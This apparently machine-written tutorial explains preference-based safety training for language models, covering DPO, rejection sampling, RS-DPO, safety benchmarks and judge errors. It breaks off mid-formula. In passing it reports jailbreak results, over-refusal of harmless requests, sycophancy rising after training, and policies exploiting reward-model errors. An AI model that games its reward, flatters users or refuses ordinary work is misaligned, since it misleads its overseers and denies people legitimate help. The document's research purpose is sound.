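# Rejection sampling combined with preference optimisation for safety training, with re-ranked preferences and representation-based reward models

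## The basics of safety training with preference data

In safety training, developers try to make a language model's harmful responses rarer. A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a request for help with a crime by giving that help. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good responses and then, often, on comparisons between better and worse ones. One method for the second step is to sample several responses from the model itself, score each for safety, and use direct preference optimisation (DPO) to shift the model towards the safer ones.

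Drawing and scoring responses takes a great deal of computation. *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model* (Deng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a variant that needs less. The variant re-ranks existing responses and derives the safety score from the model's own hidden states, the vectors of numbers it computes for each token. The method modifies a few standard formulas, and the changes are hard to judge without knowing those formulas.

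### Demonstrations and preference pairs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. When researchers treat the model as a probability distribution over responses, they call it a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

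Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to change a policy. Developers collect prompts with good responses, and training raises the probability of each token in those responses. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) describes it as imitation of high-quality demonstrations. These demonstrations contain no bad responses. In safety training, the model therefore gets examples of good refusals but no direct signal against a reply that opens with a warning and then gives the harmful instructions anyway.

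Preference pairs supply that signal. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses. A person or another model marks the better response as chosen and the worse one as rejected. Whoever builds the pairs decides what "better" means. Xu and colleagues used a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, which they had to merge. If both responses were safe, they chose the more helpful one; otherwise, they chose the safer one. Someone with other priorities could turn the same labels into different training data.

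A pair records only which response won, whereas a training algorithm needs something numerical to work with. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a reward r(x,y), a number for how good it is, and that the probability of the chosen response y_c beating the rejected response y_r depends on the gap between their rewards:

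P(y_c beats y_r) = exp(r(x,y_c)) / [exp(r(x,y_c)) + exp(r(x,y_r))] = σ(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a polite refusal has a reward of 2.0 and a half-compliant answer has a reward of 0.5. The gap is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the refusal should win about 82 comparisons in 100. A gap of 0 gives 50 in 100, and a gap of 3 gives about 95. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, because the formula uses only the gap.

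In practice nobody knows the rewards, so developers fit a reward model, usually a language model with a numerical output, by minimising −log σ(gap) over many pairs. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) checked whether the resulting probabilities match how often humans make the predicted choice. They matched very closely for reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident.

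### From a reward to the DPO loss

A policy can be trained to produce responses that a reward model scores highly, but too much of this training causes problems because the reward model is only an estimate. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the two models. The models' scores for the policy agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training scored the policy higher than the other model did, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit errors in the model it was trained against.

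The standard remedy is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The objective is then to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over responses y drawn from π, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the same responses of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. As Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, explain, a small divergence is desirable because it implies that training has largely preserved the reference model's capabilities. The positive number β sets the price of divergence.

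This problem has an exact solution:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the response's reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of those products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one.

The proof starts by dividing the objective by −β, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation of E[log(π/π_ref) − r/β]. By definition, log π\* = log π_ref + r/β − log Z(x), so this expression equals E[log(π/π\*)] − log Z(x), which is KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

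As a toy example, suppose a model can give only four responses to a request for a fake identity card, with the rewards and reference probabilities below. The other columns show the formula's results at three values of β.

| Response | Reward | Reference model | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: declines and explains how to replace a lost card | 2 | 10% | 12% | 43% | over 99.9% |
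| B: declines without explanation | 1 | 20% | 22% | 31% | under 0.1% |
| C: drops vague hints | 0 | 30% | 30% | 17% | under 0.1% |
| D: gives instructions | −1 | 40% | 36% | 9% | under 0.1% |

At β = 10 the penalty dominates and the optimal policy stays close to the reference model, while at β = 0.1 the reward dominates and nearly all the probability goes to the best response. Z(x) is easy to compute here (1.73 at β = 1) because there are only four responses to add up. For a real model it is infeasible to compute because the sum runs over every text the model could write.

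The usual way to approach the optimum was reinforcement learning: fit a reward model, let the policy generate responses, score them, adjust the policy, and repeat. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found a shortcut, which they set out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They solved the formula for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The reward of a response is β times the log of how much more probable the optimal policy makes it than the reference model does, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is therefore identical on both sides and vanishes in the subtraction, taking the one incomputable quantity with it. Writing the trainable policy π in place of π\*, and asking it to make the recorded choices as probable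 as possible, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

L = −log σ( β log[π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)] )

This loss has the same form as the one for fitting a reward model, except that the policy now supplies the rewards. Training needs only the four probabilities in the formula, with no separate reward model or reinforcement-learning loop. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the KL constraint still enters through the reference model's two probabilities.

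At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logs are zero, the predicted probability of the chosen response winning is 0.5, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Each update then raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Updates are largest for pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round, and they shrink as the predicted probability nears 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logs, so it can fall even when both responses become less probable, provided the log-probability of the rejected one falls faster.

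The parameter β in the loss determines how far the policy must move from the reference model to predict a preference with a given probability. To predict the chosen response with probability 8/9 at β = 1.5, the setting that Deng and colleagues used, the policy must make the chosen response four times as probable relative to the rejected one as it was under the reference model. At β = 0.1, the default in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the same prediction requires a factor of about a billion. Because a response's probability is a product over its tokens, a shift of roughly 10% per token is enough to produce this factor for two responses of 100 tokens each. Still, a low β permits far more movement than a high one, so results at the two settings are not directly comparable.

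### Best-of-n sampling

A reward model can also make a system safer without changing the policy. Best-of-n sampling draws n independent responses to a prompt, scores them, returns the one with the highest reward, and rejects the rest. Much of the safety literature calls this rejection sampling.

Suppose that four draws for the identity-card request produce A, B, C and D once each, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Best-of-4 shows the user A and discards the rest. The model's weights don't change, so a single fresh draw would still produce the instructions 40% of the time. DPO would instead train on the four responses. It might take A as chosen and D as rejected, and adjust the weights to make A more likely relative to D. That change would persist for every later user, with only one draw needed per answer. Four responses contain up to six such pairs, and Rafailov and colleagues used all six in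 one of their experiments.

Beirami and colleagues derived a formula for the probability of each response under best-of-n. For the four responses above, best-of-4 returns A 34% of the time, B 42%, C 21% and D 3%; it returns D only if all four draws produce it. The average reward rises from 0 to 1.08, almost exactly what the optimal policy achieves at β = 1, with slightly more divergence from the reference model (0.59 against 0.54). So in theory, best-of-n and DPO have similar effects. Beirami and colleagues also proved that the divergence of best-of-n never exceeds log n − (n−1)/n, which earlier papers had taken for its exact value. More draws increase both the reward and the divergence, but the bound on divergence grows slowly, from 0.64 for four draws to 1.84 for sixteen.

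In practice, rejection sampling uses extra compute each time the model responds, whereas reinforcement learning uses it during training. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) compared a system that drew sixteen responses and kept the least harmful with one trained by reinforcement learning on the same reward model. The sampling system was harder for human attackers to break at every model size, but it tended to stay harmless by being evasive. DPO also uses the extra compute during training, but it learns from a fixed set of responses. If these differ from what the policy now writes, a mismatch known as distribution shift, what it learns may not apply to its current responses.

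### Measuring safety

In most safety evaluations, researchers send a model prompts that invite harmful answers, collect the responses, and have each one labelled safe or unsafe. The unsafe-response rate is the share labelled unsafe; Deng and colleagues call it the toxicity rate. When the prompts are attacks, it is usually called the attack success rate (ASR), which *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) defines as the proportion of attempts that an evaluator judges successful.

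Safety results depend on the kind of prompt used. A plain harmful request asks openly for something the model ought to withhold, such as a fake identity card. An adversarial prompt, or jailbreak, asks for the same thing in a form meant to defeat the model's training, such as a role-play or an added string of characters found by an optimiser. In *SALAD-Bench*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) noted that existing models already handled about 99% of conventional harmful questions safely. When they wrapped questions in attacks, Google's Gemini answered only about 20% safely. This figure reflects unusually effective attacks, because they started with some 240,000 wrapped questions and kept the 5,000 that drew the most unsafe responses from the models they tested. It still shows that a low unsafe-response rate on plain requests is weak evidence of resistance to attack.

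Most of the labels come from judge models, because human labelling is slow and expensive, but judge models make mistakes. Deng and colleagues used two judges, one of which was Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama Guard 2 on the paper's own labelled data, where it caught 87% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 10.7% of safe ones. If those error rates held elsewhere, a model that gave unsafe responses 40% of the time would be measured at about 41%, and one that gave them 10% of the time at about 18%, so a 30-point improvement would look like one of about 23 points.

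Judges also differ in what they label harmful. Deng and colleagues also used MD-Judge, which labelled 68.3% of an untrained Llama-2 model's answers to Salad-Bench questions unsafe, while Llama Guard 2 labelled 35.2% of them unsafe. In one example, the model was asked for insults aimed at parents of many children and supplied one, which MD-Judge labelled unsafe and Llama Guard 2 labelled safe.

Wan and colleagues ran eight common evaluators on identical responses from two Llama models under attack. The reported ASR ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model, compared with 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models under the first author's labels. One evaluator rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable and another Llama-3, although the human labels showed little difference. Some evaluators count any response that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, while others count only responses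 that could plausibly do damage. An ASR therefore means little unless the evaluator is named, and small differences between studies that used different evaluators mean almost nothing.

A model that refused every request would have an unsafe-response rate of zero, so an evaluation needs harmless prompts to distinguish a safer model from a merely unhelpful one. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, and a typical trigger is a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Helpfulness and harmlessness already conflict in the training data. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful response, and that those trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the more harmless one.

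### The recurring datasets

PKU-SafeRLHF, by Ji and colleagues at Peking University, is one of two collections of preference pairs often used as training data. It has 44,600 prompts, 265,000 responses with safety labels and 166,800 preference records, many with separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Deng and colleagues, who trained on it, report 83,400 entries, half the number of preference records.

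Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, from Bai and colleagues, has a core set of 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful of two replies, so safety training has to treat their pick as the rejected response. The labels are noisy, as Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Both collections are still used, for example in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026).

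For testing, Deng and colleagues drew on a related Anthropic release of 38,961 conversations, collected by Ganguli and colleagues, in which crowdworkers tried to make models misbehave. These conversations fall somewhere between plain requests and jailbreaks, because the crowdworkers improvised their attacks and didn't use optimised prompts. AdvBench lists 520 harmful behaviours and was the most reused dataset in the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed. Its entries are plain requests, which researchers commonly combine with an attack.

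*Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) has 939 prompts that a responsible model should not follow. A response counts as harmless if it declines, disputes the premise, or gives general advice with suitable disclaimers. Salad-Bench has about 21,000 plain questions in 66 categories, in addition to the 5,000 wrapped in attacks. Some of its questions come from earlier sets, including AdvBench, Do-Not-Answer and Anthropic's red-team data, so good results on several of these benchmarks are not fully independent evidence.

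XSTest measures over-refusal using a mix of safe and unsafe prompts. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o classify each response as full refusal, partial refusal or full compliance. A model should fully comply with the safe prompts but not the unsafe ones.

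## Making preference pairs by sampling several responses and scoring them

Existing datasets such as PKU-SafeRLHF contain older responses written by other models. A developer can make new preference pairs by having the current model answer each prompt several times, scoring the answers, and pairing them according to their scores. Researchers usually call this rejection sampling, but they use the name for three different procedures, not all of which produce pairs.

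### Three procedures with one name

Best-of-n sampling, familiar from the previous section, leaves the model's weights alone.

Fine-tuning on the top-scoring responses does change the weights. The developer draws n responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward, and trains the model on it as if it were a demonstration written by a person. The other n − 1 responses are not used. If a model answers the identity-card request with A, B, C and D, this procedure trains it on the refusal in A and teaches it nothing about the instructions in D.

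In statistics, rejection sampling is a way of drawing from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. One draws from an easier distribution and discards some of the draws at random, with probabilities chosen so that the survivors follow the harder one. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, applied this to language models under the name RSO. Their hard distribution is the optimal policy π\* and their easy one is the reference model. The ratio of the two is exp(r/β)/Z(x). Dividing it by its largest possible value removes the incomputable Z(x) and leaves a simple rule:

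accept y with probability exp((r(x,y) − r_max)/β)

Here r_max is the highest reward among the candidates. In the identity-card example at β = 1, the rule always accepts A, and accepts B 37% of the time, C 14% and D 5%. It accepts about 23 of every 100 draws from the reference model, and each response's share of the accepted draws matches the β = 1 column of the earlier table.

As β approaches zero, the rule rejects everything except the top response. Liu and colleagues remove each accepted response from the pool before choosing the next, so accepting k responses at β = 0 amounts to taking the best k of N. The usual "top-k-over-N" selection is therefore the special case of their algorithm that relies entirely on the reward model. With a very large β, the rule accepts every draw regardless of its reward. Liu and colleagues tried β values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 for summarising Reddit posts, and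 0.5 did best.

The main experiments used a small policy (770 million parameters) and a larger reward model that compares two responses at a time. For each prompt, they sampled 64 candidates, used the acceptance rule to pick eight, and had the reward model label pairs of them for a DPO-style loss. On helpfulness conversations from HH-RLHF, a judge model preferred the trained policy's answers to the dataset's good answers 24.0% of the time after DPO on the stored pairs. This rose to 39.6% when the pairs came from plain samples of the fine-tuned model, and to 41.0% with the acceptance rule. Nearly all of the gain came from replacing the stored responses and labels, and only 1.4 points came from the acceptance rule. The rule mattered more on the Reddit task, where it added 2.8 of the 4.1 points gained. Fine-tuning on the winners alone scored 25.0% on the conversations, barely better than DPO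 on the stored pairs.

When human raters compared all three versions' answers to the HH-RLHF prompts, they also favoured RSO, choosing its answer 31% of the time, the plain-sample version's 22% and the stored-pair version's 15%. Liu and colleagues used only the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, so the experiments do not show whether the method makes a model safer.

### Llama 3: winners first, DPO afterwards

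A developer can combine sampling with DPO in sequence, as Meta did for its Llama 3 models in 2024. After pretraining, Meta ran six rounds of training. In each round, annotators compared responses from two different models and rated how strongly they preferred one. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. The best available chat model then generated 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and Meta added the one the reward model scored highest to the supervised fine-tuning data.

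Meta then ran DPO as a separate step, mostly on the newest batches of human comparisons, because these came from recent models and so resembled what the current policy would write. It dropped comparisons in which annotators had only a slight preference. It also added a term to the DPO loss, with a weight of 0.2, that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. This guards against cases where the loss can fall while both responses become less probable.

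For safety, Meta collected adversarial prompts, meant to draw out a harmful answer, and borderline prompts, which look similar but should get a helpful one. It tracked the rates of policy violations and false refusals together. Human vendors supplied most of the safety data, but their work contained enough errors that Meta built AI-assisted tools to check it. Meta also generated more adversarial prompts automatically. It used both kinds of prompt in supervised fine-tuning and DPO, in proportions that depended on the model's size. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to become comparably safe.

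Meta also found that safety DPO worked particularly well when the two responses in a pair had nearly orthogonal embeddings. An embedding is a vector that represents a text, and nearly orthogonal vectors have a similarity close to zero, so the two responses have little in common. For the identity-card request, this would favour pairing a refusal with a set of instructions over pairing two refusals that differ in tone. Meta published no figures for the effect, so it is hard to judge how much it matters.

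On Meta's internal tests, the largest Llama 3 model violated safety policies much less often than a competing open model, but it also refused more harmless requests. Outsiders cannot reproduce these tests. The result also reflects all stages of training combined, and the safety data came mainly from people, so Llama 3 is weak evidence about what sampled responses contribute to safety.

### RS-DPO: the samples become the pairs

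The two steps can also be fused, so that the sampled responses themselves form the DPO pairs. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, set out a clear version of this:

1. Fine-tune a base model on demonstrations. They used Llama-2-7B and 9,000 conversations.
2. For each prompt, sample k = 16 responses from the fine-tuned model.
3. Give each response a score with a reward model, here one with 6.9 billion parameters.
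4. For every pair of responses, compute σ(gap/τ), where the gap is the difference between their scores and τ is a scaling constant.
5. Keep the pair if the result exceeds a threshold η, with the higher-scoring response as chosen.
6. Run DPO on the kept pairs, with the fine-tuned model as the reference model.

Sixteen responses form 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs. The condition σ(gap/τ) > η means gap > τ · log(η/(1 − η)), so with τ = 1 and η = 0.85 the reward gap must exceed about 1.73. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the higher-scoring response in each pair that meets this condition has more than an 85% chance of being preferred, based on the reward model's scores.

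Khaki and colleagues generated and scored 164,800 responses to 10,300 prompts from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. These responses form over 1.2 million pairs, but only 32,640 (2.6%, or roughly three per prompt) passed at η = 0.85. Each kept pair therefore required about five sampled responses before DPO began.

The RS-DPO paper compares RS-DPO with several other ways of using the same prompts, using MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn tasks, and GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model.

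| Training after the first fine-tuning | Training examples | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.90 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8% |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.85 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2% |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.80 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7% |
| DPO on best-versus-worst pairs | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5% |
| DPO on the dataset's original pairs | 10,300 | 5.26 | 65.3% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 10,300 | 5.22 | 69.2% |
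| DPO on best-versus-random pairs | 10,300 | 5.07 | 70.0% |
| Fine-tuning on winners only | 10,300 | 4.84 | 60.2% |

RS-DPO scores highest on both AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, but some of the differences are small. AlpacaEval has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the 1.7-point lead of RS-DPO at η = 0.85 over best-versus-worst pairs could easily be chance. Two nearly identical settings give a rough idea of the noise on MT-Bench. Khaki and colleagues varied both τ and η, although both only change the required gap. The gap must exceed 1.388 with τ = 0.8 and η = 0.85, and 1.386 with τ = 1 and η = 0.80. These settings kept 63,796 and 63,938 pairs, so the training data must have been nearly identical. The models scored 5.31 and 5.36 on MT-Bench and 77.3% and 79.7% on AlpacaEval. RS-DPO's MT-Bench lead of 0.15 over best-versus-worst pairs is larger than the 0.05 difference between these two models,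 so it looks real but modest.

The comparison may also understate the losing methods. Because of memory limits, Khaki and colleagues ran PPO with both the policy and the reward model compressed to 8-bit numbers, which may have hurt its performance. They fine-tuned on winners for only one round, whereas Meta repeated the process six times. The clearest result is perhaps the contrast between winners-only fine-tuning (4.84) and best-versus-worst DPO (5.34). Both used the same prompts and reward model, and they differed mainly in whether training also used a bad response.

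The evidence is mixed for Khaki and colleagues' claim that the method is robust to a weaker reward model. On a different dataset, with a reward model trained on less data, RS-DPO scored 5.31 at η = 0.80 but only 5.13 at η = 0.90, below both best-versus-worst pairs (5.24) and winners-only fine-tuning (5.15). The weaker reward model's scores were closer together, so only 3,449 pairs passed the stricter threshold. With the stronger reward model, η = 0.80 was instead the worst of the three settings. A threshold that suits one reward model can therefore leave too few or too many training pairs with another.

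Khaki and colleagues trained on helpfulness prompts and tested on general instruction-following, and they say their findings may not extend to harmlessness. RS-DPO is a template for safety training, but they did not test whether it makes models safer.

### Rules for choosing the pairs

Best-versus-worst selection yields exactly one pair per prompt, even if all sixteen responses are equally good. If every response is a sound refusal, the pair trains the model on a difference in wording or length that the reward model happened to score higher. A threshold on the score gap avoids this by yielding no pairs for such a prompt. It also yields more pairs for prompts that get a mix of safe and unsafe responses. If only the gap between a safe and an unsafe response is large enough to pass, a request that the model refuses eight times out of sixteen yields 64 pairs, and one that it refuses fifteen times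 yields 15. This concentrates training on requests that the model answers inconsistently, which is probably what a safety developer wants, though a few such prompts could supply most of the pairs.

Later work has produced several compromises. *OffSeeker* (2026), which concerns AI agents for research tasks, takes the top two and bottom two attempts at each task and forms all four pairs between them, so that the comparison doesn't rest on a single extreme score. *MINT* (2026) uses a frozen judge model to score several candidates on more than one objective, combines the scores, and has a margin setting for selecting pairs. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) first discards prompts whose responses barely vary in either helpfulness or safety, then pairs the most helpful response with the least helpful. The more helpful response is labelled "chosen", and safety enters the loss only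 as a margin. If the margin has too little weight, training can favour a response that is helpful but harmful.

Another approach is to guarantee a quality gap between the two responses by choosing which models write them. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model family, the developers paired good responses with much worse ones, on the theory that the difference between the two matters more than the quality of either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 125,000 of the pairs set a response from a 32-billion-parameter model against one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and another 125,000 relied on a GPT judge. It also reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO. Training only on the big-model-versus-small-model pairs raised the rate more than training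 only on the judged ones. A large gap makes DPO easier, but it may include differences that the developer never intended to teach.

### Safer models yield fewer safety pairs

For safety, the most useful pair has one safe and one unsafe response to the same request. Whether sampling supplies one depends on how safe the model already is. If each response to a prompt is independently safe with probability p, all n responses are safe with probability p^n and all are unsafe with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of getting at least one of each is

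1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

| Safe responses | Usable prompts, n = 8 | Usable prompts, n = 16 | Responses per usable prompt, n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | 8 |
| 90% | 57% | 81% | 14 |
| 99% | 8% | 15% | 104 |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 1.6% | about 1,000 |

If a model answers harmful requests safely 90% of the time, sampling eight responses per prompt gives a usable pair for 57% of prompts. At 99%, this falls to about 8%. Drawing more samples per prompt raises the percentage of usable prompts but not the efficiency, because unsafe responses remain rare. At 99%, sampling two responses per prompt requires about 101 responses for each usable prompt, almost the same as sampling eight.

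These figures are upper limits because p varies between prompts and the formula is concave in p, so any variation lowers the true yield below the value at the average p. For example, a model could be 90% safe overall by always refusing 90% of requests and always complying with the other 10%. No prompt would then produce a mixed set, although the formula predicts 57% at p = 0.9.

Harder prompts are the obvious remedy, and Meta similarly made its annotation prompts more complex as Llama 3 improved. Translation can also make prompts harder. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested open models on 200 harmful requests in 60 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B gave no unsafe answers to the English originals but answered 13.7% of the translations unsafely. If its sampled responses failed at the same rates, eight samples per prompt would yield no safety pairs in English but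 could yield them for up to 69% of the translated prompts. For Qwen3.5-27B, which failed on 0.4% of the translations, the maximum would be about 3%. Random sampling might produce somewhat more failures than these rates suggest, because the paper recorded only one response per prompt, built by taking the likeliest token at each step.

Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens more random, also helps up to a point. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a paper on training a safety classifier, compared temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. The yield of preference pairs rose with temperature across this range, but at 1.2 many outputs were too garbled to contain a readable label, and the final setting was 0.8. Garbled responses are also poor examples of unsafe behaviour, because the model would hardly ever produce them in normal use.

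### When the reward model is wrong

A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model made a mistake, and sampling more responses creates more chances for a mistake. Suppose that 2% of a model's answers open with a firm refusal and then give the harmful instructions anyway, and that the reward model scores these above all others. At least one such answer appears for 8% of prompts with 4 samples, 28% with 16, and 73% with 64. Best-of-n returns a bad answer every time one appears, so a larger n makes the system more harmful while the average reward goes up.

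This is the best-of-n version of the over-optimisation that Bai and colleagues saw in reinforcement learning. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which performance declined once n went above 16. In that experiment, 25% of the preference labels were noise, which is about the level of disagreement among real annotators.

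In a milder example from RSO's experiments, Liu and colleagues compared random pairing of the eight selected responses with a knockout tournament, which produces more pairs among high-scoring responses. The tournament raised the trained policy's win rate from 92.4% to 93.4% according to the reward model, but the win rate fell slightly, from 71.9% to 71.7%, according to an independent judge.

Combining rejection sampling with DPO trains scoring errors into the model's weights. If one of sixteen responses is overrated, RS-DPO can use it as the chosen response in up to 15 pairs, while best-versus-worst selection would use it only once. DPO would then teach the model to write more responses like it. A gap threshold would not prevent this, because the overrated response has the largest score gaps.

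Regularised best-of-n is one reply to the problem. It subtracts a penalty from each score before choosing the winner. If the penalty is the KL divergence from the reference model, the rule has a simple form. A policy that always returns y has a divergence of −log π_ref(y|x), so the rule picks the response that maximises

r(x,y) + β log π_ref(y|x)

An improbable response now needs a higher score to be selected. A second version penalises a response according to the average distance between its embedding and those of the other samples. Ichihara and colleagues also tried a penalty based only on length, which did as well as or better than the more complicated methods in their tests on HH-RLHF and another dataset.

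Ichihara and colleagues also explain why such penalties help, using a version that samples its answer from the distribution that best trades reward against divergence. They show that this distribution, which has the form of the optimal policy π\* from which RSO samples, maximises the expected reward in the worst case over a set of possible errors in the reward model. The set permits large overestimates only for responses that the reference model rarely generates. For β = 1, the score of a response with a probability of 1 in 1,000 could be too high by up to 6.9, and that of a response with a probability of 40% by only 0.9.

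That assumption suits a chatbot whose usual behaviour is acceptable. It suits safety training less well, because the usual response may be harmful. In the identity-card example, the reference model writes the instructions (D) 40% of the time and the helpful refusal (A) only 10% of the time. With β above about 3.5, the KL-regularised rule picks D, even though every reward is correct. A safety developer therefore has to set β high enough to limit exploitation of the reward model's mistakes, but low enough to avoid preserving the behaviour that training is meant to remove.

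### Adjusting the number of samples to the prompt

With a fixed n, a prompt that the model always handles well gets as many samples as one that it often gets wrong. Adaptive methods decide how many samples to draw after looking at the first few. In *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) draw one batch, examine the rewards, and then decide whether to draw a second and how large to make it.

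Raw rewards are hard to compare across prompts, so they convert each one to a value u between 0 and 1, the share of the model's responses to that prompt that would score lower. If the best response so far has value u, the expected improvement from N more samples is

(1 − u) − (1 − u^(N+1))/(N + 1)

Eight more samples raise u, the fraction of the model's responses that the best one so far beats, by 0.39 on average when u is 0.5, but by only 0.03 when it is 0.9. The method draws the second batch when the expected improvement outweighs a predicted penalty for computation and waiting time. In practice u is unknown, so a regression fitted on other prompts estimates it. In simulations, Jacobson and colleagues reached the same reward as ordinary best-of-n with a lower penalty. They also review methods that draw one response at a time, methods that share a fixed budget across many prompts, and a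 method that abandons weak responses before they are finished.

All of these methods are designed to find one good response per prompt. DPO pairs also need a bad response, so for safety data a more natural rule is to stop as soon as the samples include one safe and one unsafe response. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability p, the expected number of draws is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1. For a prompt that the model answers safely half the time this is 3, compared with 8 for a fixed n of eight. At 90% safe it is about 10, compared with the 14 responses per usable prompt in the table above. At 99% it is 100, compared with 104. Adaptive sampling therefore saves the largest share of draws when the model answers safely about half the time, and almost none when it is nearly always safe. In the latter case a developer would need to cap the number of draws and would still have to look for harder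 prompts. Deng and colleagues try to avoid this sampling altogether by re-ranking existing responses.

### Use in 2026

Some developers still train on sampled pairs with DPO. *Ministral 3* (2026), the report on a family of small models from the French company Mistral, describes an online form of the fused method. For each example, the current policy writes two responses, and a reward model estimates the probability q that the first is better. The loss then counts the first response as chosen with weight q and the second with weight 1 − q, so an uncertain comparison has little effect. Because the samples always come from the current policy, they don't go out of date during training as RS-DPO's do. Mistral found that this aligned the models with human preferences significantly better than the offline version. It also corrected one known fault with a simple rule that any response stuck in an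 endless loop loses automatically. These results are for general preferences. Two samples per prompt would be a slow way to gather safety pairs, because if 90% of responses were safe, only 18% of prompts would give one safe and one unsafe response.

DPO is also still used without reinforcement learning. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese and English model family that went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, with no further training.

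*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model from the Chinese video company Bilibili, trained on preference pairs from different sources for different goals. For writing tasks, the team sampled responses from the model, scored them with a reward model and paired them by score, much as in the fused method. For safety, they used a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, to make the model refuse, and took that refusal as the chosen response. This helps when a model refuses too rarely for ordinary sampling to produce both refusals and compliant answers, but not when it rarely complies. The team had also tried refusals written by people, but rejected them because they made the model refuse too much and lose other abilities.

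## Why the source of the responses matters for safety

Li and colleagues blame the poor results of Bilibili's human-written refusals on their high perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. DPO had to change the model a great deal to make these refusals likely, which is an example of distribution shift.

Distribution shift here is the difference between μ(y|x), the distribution that produced the responses in the preference data, and π(y|x), the policy in training. There is no shift when the model has just sampled the responses itself, but there is from the start when people or other models wrote them. Shift also builds up during training on the model's own samples, because π changes while the stored responses stay the same. The DPO loss is an average over μ, but users receive responses from π, so a low loss is evidence only about responses that the data contain.

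### Responses that the loss never compares

Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that has only three possible responses. The reference model gives y₁ and y₂ half the time each and never gives y₃. The dataset has a single comparison, in which y₁ beats y₂. If the trained policy gives y₁ with probability a and y₂ with probability b, the DPO loss is

log(1 + (b/a)^β)

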